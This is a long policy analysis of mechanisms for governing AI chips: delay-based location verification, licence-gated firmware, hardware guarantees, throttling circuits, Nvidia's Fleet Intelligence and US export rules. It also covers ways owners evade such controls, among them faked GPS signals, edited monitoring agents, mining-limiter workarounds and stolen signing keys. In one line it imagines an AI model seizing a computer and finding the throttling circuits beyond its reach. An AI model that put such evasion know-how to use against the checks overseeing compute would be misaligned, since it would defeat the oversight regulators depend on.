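Using reply delays to establish location is harder near borders. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so even a server on the nearest Taiwanese shore would need a reply within 1.3 ms to rule out the mainland. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a method on cloud GPUs by comparing measured delays with one true and eleven false data centre locations. The method accepted the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones.

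*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by the think tank IAPS that is separate from the design note, puts the precision of delay-based methods between about 10 and 1,000 km. GPS is far more precise, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals. Some delay-based methods gain precision by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the physical maximum. This lets an owner with an unusually fast private line make a chip look closer than it is. The 100t limit prevents this as long as the signal travels through ordinary fibre.

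Adding location tracking would be cheap by chip industry standards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s. Nvidia has developed its own version as software that customers can choose to install, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. A chip must be running and connected to respond, so the method cannot track chips in transit. It also locates only the chip, and the user may be renting it from another country.

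### Firmware that needs a licence

Signed firmware is the strongest control point in the existing stack, because the chip's signature check stops the owner from replacing the firmware. A limit in firmware could apply to every kernel, whoever wrote it. Much of Nvidia's apparent power over software therefore comes from its control of the hardware, and it would not have that power if CUDA ran on another company's chips.

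Offline licensing would use this power to make a chip's permission to run expire. Two earlier policy reports had proposed the general idea. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that could arrive in a firmware update. Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains a chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The chip uses it as follows:

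1. After a secure start-up, the chip looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than the last one used, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
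5. The meter counts down. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The owner could request licences by email and load them by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection. The chip would not report anything about the model it was running.

The length of a licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop a chip. With weekly licences, a chip could run for up to a week after the regulator stopped renewing them, and longer if the owner had saved unused ones. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but the chip must record each licence it uses in memory that the owner cannot reset. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one per licence, each licence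 would have to last about two and a half weeks for the chip to run for five years.

Nvidia would keep ultimate control of the system. The chip checks licences against a number that identifies the regulator, and that number is part of the firmware Nvidia signs. Nvidia could change the regulator or remove the check by signing a different version. Petrie wants regulators rather than chip makers to decide who gets a licence, and suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators. But anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key could still bypass all of them.

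Chips already in use would first need the new firmware, and their owners could decline to install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications. Once an owner had installed it, rollback protection could prevent a return to the old version. Rollback protection uses a counter on the chip that records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, and the counter can only go up.

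Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but did not build either. The case for using existing H100s relies on a brief description of their security features in an Nvidia product document. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however, says the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be necessary. Physical attacks might also defeat the licence check. Petrie expects such attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, so the design may restrain a large cluster better than it restrains a determined owner with a few chips.

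### Guarantees built into the hardware

Petrie's licence can stop a chip but doesn't show what the chip was doing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to do both. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a small "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. Depending on where it sits, it could read the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic or power use. It then signs a certificate that the work complied, without revealing the model. If someone tries to open the secure enclosure around the hardware, the enclosure either shows evidence of tampering or disables the chip.

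The design also divides control of the signing keys, so any change to the rules could require approval from several parties, such as a group of governments. The processor's design would be public, so buyers could check it for back doors. Foreign customers might therefore accept a flexHEG more readily than a licence check inside Nvidia's closed firmware.

The drawback is how long this would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the components to all leading chip designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of about four to eight years. Modifying replaceable parts, such as the network cards that connect servers, could be faster. They mention an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but the full system remains a proposal.

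Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026 and found a similar gap across the field. Cloud billing records, physical inspections and export controls are available now, and delay-based location checks could follow soon. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most still require research: counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model and switching chips off by licence.

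Ansari argues that such mechanisms can be useful even if they can be broken. For companies, breaking them has to cost more than complying. States have the laboratories to open and alter a chip, but doing so thousands of times would be impractical and might leave evidence for inspectors to find. A flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

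### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Switching a chip off also stops any harmless work it is doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and colleagues, July 2026) proposes circuits that would slow AI models more than most other programs. The circuits would restrict the chip's fast internal memory by shrinking a shared cache, delaying its responses, limiting how often it can respond, or restricting access to the small memories inside the chip's cores.

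In simulations, the strongest single restrictions cut performance by about 80 percent, but different restrictions slowed different stages of a language model's work. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its size slowed reading a prompt by 80 percent but generating an answer by only 3 percent. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had almost exactly the opposite effect. An authority that wanted to slow both stages would therefore need to combine restrictions. Six other kinds of GPU program generally slowed much less, although one was also sensitive to the restriction on the cores' memories.

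Each mechanism would add very little circuitry, at most about 10,700 flip-flops (which store one bit each) on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The slowest restriction took full effect after about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on Nvidia's A100.

Ma and colleagues tested the design on a simulated A100 and have not built a chip. They measured only how it affects finished models, so its effect on training is unknown. The design also does not specify who or what decides to slow the chip, which could be a detector on the chip or an outside authority that sends a signed command.

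The circuits have no software controls, so an AI model that took over the computer could not switch them off. For the same reason, Nvidia could not add the circuits to existing chips with an update. GPUs can already change their clock speeds, and lowering one of these speeds reduced simulated performance by up to 87 percent. Firmware might be able to lower it on current chips, but that would slow other programs too.

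### What is the chip training, and for what?

The tools closest to deployment can identify a chip, narrow down its location and measure how hard it is working. Export enforcement needs much of this information, but safety oversight also requires information about what a model can do, what data it learned from and how the developer plans to use it. A medical model and one that helps design pathogens could draw the same power during training. Rahman and Tajdari avoided reading model weights and training data because labs would object to a monitor that exposed their secrets.

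Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and use as separate questions. To check use, they look at the customer's business rather than the chip. An exporter could compare the customer's stated purpose with its line of work, or an auditor could examine how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied. They rate the first method's effectiveness as low and the second's as medium, compared with high for delay-based location checks.

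Measuring computing load can also miss dangerous work. According to Ansari, fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used for its original training. A developer can also train a large model, keep it private and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below a reporting threshold.

The framework layer comes closest to showing what a developer is training, because its code specifies the model and loads the data. But the owner can change this layer more easily than any other, so a regulator would need to inspect the lab's code and data, or rely on protected hardware to do so, to get trustworthy evidence. A flexHEG could record a hash of the training data, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and compare it with the hashes of forbidden datasets, though changing a single character in the file would change the hash. Even a complete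 record of the data would not show what the model was for, since a developer can decide that after training.

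## What happened when chip makers used software to limit or track use?

Nvidia has tried several times to control how its chips are used after selling them, through licence terms, drivers and monitoring software. Until 2025 its reasons were mostly commercial. It designed none of these measures for AI safety, but they tested whether customers would obey a limit when they had a reason not to.

### Limits by contract

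At the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce drivers to bar users from deploying the software in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia makes GeForce cards for gamers, but they also run CUDA, and university labs and small cloud companies had been buying them for AI. A GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 at launch, while a V100, Nvidia's data-centre card at the time, cost around $10,000. The V100 was better, but for most work it was far less than fourteen times as fast.

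A card cannot compute without a driver, so a condition on the driver in effect restricted use of the card. Nvidia said that it had not designed GeForce cards to run around the clock in crowded racks, and that it did not intend to stop researchers with small projects. The licence did not define "data centre".

The driver also didn't check where it was running, so enforcement was left to Nvidia's lawyers. The company said it expected to resolve problems by talking to customers case by case, and no lawsuit over the clause is publicly known. Services such as RunPod and Vast.ai have since openly rented out GeForce cards. For a small company, the saving was large and a lawsuit seemed unlikely.

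The biggest cloud companies stayed with data-centre cards. They depend on Nvidia for scarce chips and would not want to offend it, but they also had technical reasons. Data-centre cards have more memory, and from 2022 new GeForce cards lacked NVLink, the fast connection Nvidia's chips use to exchange results, which made them a poor choice for large training runs regardless of the licence.

The CUDA licence contains a different limit. Since 2021, its online version has forbidden users to reverse engineer the output of Nvidia's tools to translate it for another company's chips. Few people noticed until early 2024, when users found the clause in the files that come with CUDA. It seems aimed at translation layers, which let programs already compiled for CUDA run on other hardware.

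The clause does not stop developers from porting their own source code. A lab that wrote its own kernels can rewrite or recompile them for an AMD or Huawei chip without reverse-engineering the output of Nvidia's compiler. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer with its own porting tool, said publicly that the clause did not affect it. The clause matters more to a company that has only the compiled program, but it may not always be valid, because EU law overrides contract terms that forbid certain kinds of decompilation needed to make programs work together.

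Nvidia does not appear to have sued anyone over this clause either. ZLUDA, the best-known translation layer, lost much of its published code in 2024, but that was because AMD, which had paid for the work, withdrew permission to publish it. The developer soon began rebuilding it with another backer's support.

A safety condition in the CUDA licence would have the same weakness. It could influence companies that Nvidia can identify, sue or refuse to supply, but it would have little effect on a Chinese developer with government support, or on anyone whose violation went undetected. CUDA sends Nvidia no information that would reveal a violation.

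### The mining limiter

In February 2021, Nvidia introduced a software limit on cryptocurrency mining. Miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia wanted its GeForce cards to go to gamers and planned to sell miners a separate line of processors.

The GeForce RTX 3060 came with a driver that checked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. Games and most other programs ran normally. Nvidia said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware authenticated one another, so users could not easily remove the limiter.

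The first version lasted less than three weeks. In mid-March, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that restored the full mining speed, then admitted that it had included the wrong code. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Nvidia could fully fix the problem only on new cards. Cards shipped from May onwards needed a later driver, so the test driver did not work on them.

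Nvidia extended the limiter to several other new GeForce models that May. By August, mining programs could run the limited cards at about 70 percent of full speed, and in May 2022 one program restored full speed. The limiter had slowed miners to some degree for about fourteen months. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and the GeForce generation that Nvidia released the next month had no limiter.

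Gamers had little reason to object, since the limit did not affect them and might have helped them find a card. Miners lost money every hour the limit worked, and they could share any workaround online for free. They could also buy from AMD, which said in March 2021 that it would not block mining or any other kind of work on its cards.

The limiter also made Nvidia a target of the hacking group Lapsus$, which stole a large amount of the company's data in February 2022 and demanded that it remove the limiter. The files the group leaked included two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. These certificates were not the keys that authenticate firmware on Nvidia's AI chips. A theft of those keys would be much worse for a scheme such as Petrie's offline licensing, which works only if nobody but the chip maker can sign firmware.

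The limiter is the closest Nvidia has come to controlling what a chip computes. Ethereum mining was easier to recognise than AI training because miners all ran the same public algorithm, while labs constantly change how they train. But a limit could be easier to enforce against frontier labs. A mining business could operate anonymously with a few dozen cards, whereas a frontier lab needs thousands of chips, is easy to identify, and would have to explain to a regulator why it was running an unapproved driver.

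### The H20 dispute

In 2025 the US government, rather than Nvidia, became the likely source of new limits. That spring, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. The bill did not require a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely, but some policy writers favoured one. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, critics warned that even location tracking would make customers worry about their privacy and could lead to more intrusive controls.

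The dispute centred on the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China. The US government had blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and hand over documents. It cited the calls in Congress for tracking and claims by American experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down was already mature. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, then demanded convincing proof that the chips were secure.

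Nvidia replied within days that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. It argued that hackers would eventually find any hidden means of access, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, which had damaged trust in US equipment. Nvidia rejected some people's view that the feature that finds a lost phone was a model for a kill switch, because the phone's owner can turn that feature off. Export Compliance Daily quoted the company as saying that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

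Customers could not easily verify the denial because Nvidia's firmware is closed. Even a chip with no kill switch could receive one in a later update, since Nvidia controls the signatures. Petrie's proposal had publicly described how an update might make H100s stop working without a licence. An owner could refuse the update, but a Chinese buyer planning to use a chip for five years would have to consider what Washington might demand from Nvidia in that time.

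In August, according to press reports, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia told some suppliers to pause work on it. Fear of backdoors was probably only part of the reason, since Beijing was already promoting domestic chips and a security warning is a convenient way to steer purchases towards them. Congress had not passed the bill and Nvidia had not added tracking to the H20, but the American proposals were enough to give the regulator a public reason for its warning, so the United States lost some trust before it gained any oversight.

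US authorities were meanwhile tracking some shipments with physical devices. Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* describes trackers in servers from Dell and Supermicro. Resellers in Asia reportedly removed them before sending the servers on. A tracker in the packaging or the server case stops being useful once someone finds it. Software that identifies the chip itself would keep working in another case or another building, as long as the owner runs it.

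### Nvidia's optional tracking tool

By December 2025, Nvidia had built location verification software. The company had demonstrated it privately and planned to offer it as an optional update, according to a Reuters report carried in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). An Nvidia official expected the software's delay-based location estimates to be about as precise as those of other internet services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

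Nvidia presented the product, later called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way to keep data centres running well. An operator with thousands of GPUs wants to know which ones are overheating, idle or about to fail. In its announcement, Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and repeated that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The software could read a chip's condition but not change its settings.

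These choices answered most of the objections from the summer, but they also made the tool weak against smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called it a possible deterrent but noted that somebody who had smuggled chips into China would have no reason to install a program that reported the chips' location. Nvidia also could not use the program to switch the chips off.

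### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026 and is free. The customer installs a small monitoring program on each server. The program sends its readings to a service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a new machine appears on the dashboard within about five minutes, and the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

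| Data | Does the chip sign it? | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and firmware | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | Whether a genuine chip with approved firmware answered |
| Location estimate | Only the chip's identity | Roughly where the chip was |
| Versions of the driver, CUDA and operating system | No | Which software the machine reported |
| Power, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilisation | No | How busy the machine appeared to be |
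| Time of last contact | No | When the machine stopped reporting |

The agent also records errors, network activity and the use of processors and disks. It does not collect model weights, training data or prompts. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone inspect and modify it. The company says the agent uses less than 100 MB of memory and 1 percent of a server's processor time. Customers can write the agent's output to a file on their own machine to see what it would send. In offline mode, it writes only to such files.

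Publishing the agent's code makes it easier to trust that it does not spy on customers, but does not stop customers from falsifying its reports. An owner could edit the program to report lower power use, and the published licence allows anyone to make such changes. The service at Nvidia's end and the firmware on the chip remain closed source.

The integrity check is harder to fool. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent has the chip attest to its firmware. A separate Nvidia service compares the result with the values Nvidia recorded when it built that firmware version, and returns a pass or a fail. Because Nvidia controls both the reference values and the service, an outside auditor has to trust Nvidia's verdict. Nvidia offers the check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence also monitors older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but does not run the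 check on them, even though they contain attestation keys.

Later versions added features that would suit an audit. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list inventory reports that customers can download as PDFs signed by Nvidia. The signature shows that a report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its power readings were true when the service received them.

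The service also keeps evidence of chips that stop reporting. Its dashboard shows what share of machines has been online over the past ten days. Customers can have the service remove machines that have been offline for a long time, but it records each removal and still lists the machines in inventory reports. An auditor who also had Nvidia's sales records could list the chips that a company bought but never enrolled, or that stopped reporting a month after delivery, and that list might be the most useful evidence. Most of those chips would probably be broken, in repair or in storage, but someone would have to visit the site to find out. Nvidia plans to continue its own inspections after delivery.

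Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that delay-based methods of locating chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best. By the conservative calculation from the speed of light in fibre, placing a chip within 20 miles would require a reply within about a third of a millisecond. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. A well-resourced owner might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, according to the same report.

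### From an option to a condition of sale

Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool less optional in stages. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A company could still refuse, but it would give up a status that helps it attract customers and work with Nvidia.

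After BIS issued new rules on remote access to chips that month, server makers including Dell and Supermicro were told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). Getting new chips at all then became a more pressing concern for cloud companies in those countries.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to combat smuggling by letting these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the wider compliance programme as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA was under pressure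 at the time, and its chief executive was about to answer questions in Congress about reports that advanced chips had reached China.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia announced no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing, and did not say whether BIS would receive data outside audits. The requirement as announced also leaves out American cloud companies and businesses that buy chips for their own use. A smuggler could avoid it by buying through a company that does not rent out chips.

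Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Compared with the roughly 9.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI's estimates credit to Nvidia through late 2025, that is about 1 percent:

100,000 / 9,500,000 ≈ 1.1%.

The true share is probably lower, because Nvidia sold many more chips during 2026. The total also includes chips that have failed or are not yet running, but removing those would not change the share much. For comparison, xAI's first large training cluster held about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2024, and Nvidia operates several hundred thousand in its own cloud service. The new requirement should raise the share. The size of the increase depends on how many chips non-US neoclouds own and whether Nvidia applies the requirement to chips it has already sold them.

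### Why customers might accept it

The first customers had a practical reason to install Fleet Intelligence. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tried it before its release, and Lambda's chief scientist praised its early warnings of hardware failures in Nvidia's launch post. The praise is marketing, but the benefit is plausible because a failed GPU can interrupt a job running on thousands of others. Operators therefore gain from monitoring even if no regulator asks for a report.

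Companies in Southeast Asia have a stronger reason to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, because it may help them get chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. But he feared the new export rules would delay honest customers who had already passed background checks and end up "vilifying an entire region".

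The reseller's reasoning fits the earlier model of leverage, though other neoclouds may reason differently. Installing a free program is a small burden for a company, while losing access to Nvidia's chips could end its business. Miners in 2021 faced the opposite choice, because the limiter halved their income from a card and they could buy AMD's cards instead. The H20's buyers had the most to fear from tracking because they were its intended target, and their own government was warning them against the chip.

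Customers could become less accepting if they came to expect further requirements. In August 2025, Nvidia defended optional features under the user's control. By December it was offering one, and less than a year later it had decided to make that feature compulsory for a large group of foreign customers. Critics who warned that tracking would expand can now cite these steps. None of them lets Nvidia disable a chip, and the company has not proposed that. But a neocloud choosing hardware for the next five years may reasonably ask what Nvidia will require next.

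It is too early to know how neoclouds will respond, because Nvidia announced the requirement without a start date and none has yet had to choose between complying and buying other chips. Early compliance would be weak evidence of long-term acceptance, since a company can install the agent this year while testing chips from AMD or Huawei for its next purchase.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company's Fleet Intelligence tool was meant to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

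### Could Fleet Intelligence reveal how a lab develops AI?

Nvidia intends the requirement to show where chips are. Like other location checks, it would not reveal who was renting a chip or what they were training.

The other readings could reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training from measurements of power, temperature, memory and similar quantities, and the Fleet Intelligence agent collects many of the same ones. A year of such records might also allow a rough estimate of how much computing a cluster had done. Suppose 10,000 H100s appeared fully busy for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. If each averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of its specified peak for 16-bit numbers, the total would be

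10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is twice the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. An auditor who saw these records would have good reason to ask the operator what had been running. It might have been one large model, a hundred small ones, or a chatbot serving millions of users. The estimate would also be uncertain, because Nvidia's usual utilisation figure measures the share of time a chip is busy, not how close it comes to its peak speed.

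Nvidia does not offer such a service, and adding one would make the tool harder to accept. Neoclouds would be reporting on their customers' work as well as their own inventory, and an AI lab might move to a provider that did not report on its work. The chip would also have to sign the readings. It currently signs only evidence of its identity and firmware, which is enough for an export audit but does not show what the chip has been computing.

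## Who has the power to use the software for oversight?

Nvidia could make Fleet Intelligence a condition of doing business because it sells the chips, and its customers had reason to agree because the US government decides who may receive them. Governments have the strongest legal powers over the software stack, and chip makers have the most direct technical control. PyTorch's maintainers and the AI labs that use it also have some influence, but a customer who objects can usually avoid that influence.

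### What US export rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), these powers let BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of items under US jurisdiction, and restrict supplies to foreign parties it considers a threat. Software counts as an item, even when it is downloaded.

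| Part of the stack | Do the export rules apply? | When does a supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch source code | No, because it is public | Almost never |
| CUDA and closed drivers | Most likely | For blacklisted companies, embargoed countries and some other cases |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | For China and some other countries, companies based in China, and data centres that serve those companies on a large scale |
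| Published model weights | No, because they are public | Almost never |
| A model that people use online | Disputed | The Commerce Department demanded one for two Anthropic models in June 2026 |

BIS's regulations exempt software once its owner has published it, meaning that the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. The exemption has narrow exceptions, mainly for some encryption code. PyTorch qualifies because anyone can download the source code and redistribute it. CUDA is also free to download, but Nvidia's licence limits redistribution, so the regulations most likely still cover it.

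The exemption covers the code but not every service connected with it. An American engineer can post an improvement to PyTorch on a public website, and Huawei can use it like anyone else. The same engineer would normally need a licence to privately send Huawei a closed library of tuned kernels.

Whether closed software needs a US export licence usually depends more on the recipient than on the program. Nvidia can send CUDA to most customers in most countries without a licence. But suppliers need one to send almost anything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary commercial software, to a company on BIS's Entity List, and BIS generally refuses to grant it. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and BIS added the Chinese AI lab Zhipu in January 2025.

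The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has punished companies for supplying software to listed organisations. In July 2025 it imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software. The bureau's *News and Updates* (2026) describes how employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knowingly transferred technology to organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military. But a listed company may still be able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. A September 2025 rule applied the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS suspended it that November and has extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

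The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to some goods and software made entirely abroad, if their production relied on certain American technology or software. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for supplying Huawei and its affiliates with $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software. The same rule stops TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence, because TSMC's factories depend on American tools. The US government therefore already gains leverage from dependence on American technology, but mainly on the technology used to make chips rather than the software used to program them.

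BIS also clarified its controls on software keys in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Broadly, a key that unlocks a controlled program or device is subject to the same kind of control as that program or device. This could matter for a design such as Petrie's offline licensing, in which a chip regularly needs a new licence file. The government could stop a blacklisted company's chips from working by forbidding anyone to send the company new files.

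Most of these powers let the government block a supply. BIS can also obtain information by attaching conditions to the licences it grants. For example, conditions published in the Federal Register for some chip sales to China require the buyer to screen remote users. BIS could probably require attestation or a monitoring program in the same way, but only for exports that need a licence, so the requirement would not apply to an American lab training a dangerous model in the United States.

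### The remote access rules of November 2026

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that advanced chips already needed a licence if they were going to a company with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if the chips were being sent to another country. But a cloud company in Singapore could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese lab. Senators from both parties had complained about such arrangements in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

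The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone exporting advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau considers each application individually.

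In BIS's regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting enough computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to obtain one, or until 17 February 2027.

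Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

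12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is small by frontier standards. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese lab might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten companies. The rule counts data centres together only if they are networked to share work. Splitting one large training run between unconnected sites would be difficult, but the lab could use them for smaller experiments or to run finished models.

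The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. To use this exemption, a data centre has to know what its Chinese customer is running, which is much harder to establish than a chip's location. Fleet Intelligence does not show what a customer is running. Rahman and Tajdari did not design their classifier to tell a recommender from a language model. The data centre would probably have to rely on the customer's word or inspect the customer's code.

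BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk of smuggling there. US companies operating in those countries are exempt if the required reports are made. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. In the model of coercion described earlier, such broad threats give countries more reason to develop an alternative, even if each licence condition is mild.

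The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS will still have to enforce the rule, and can revise it after a public comment period that ends on 19 January 2027.

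The law may also change. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deployments open to challenge. Martin reports that Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide but has asked Congress to write it into law.

### The Chip Security Act

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill that featured in the H20 dispute. Its supporters have since tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill by mid-October.

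The Act was still under negotiation in mid-November, as one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might include. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. The Act was a proposal at the start of that month.

In the committee's version, Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and would have to help establish whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would also qualify. Because Commerce would choose the method, it could satisfy the law without changing any software. Rehman points out that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection, so random visits would work better.

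The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia already offers location software.

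### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Commerce exercised much more direct control over AI models in June 2026. On 12 June it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

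A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 triggered the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

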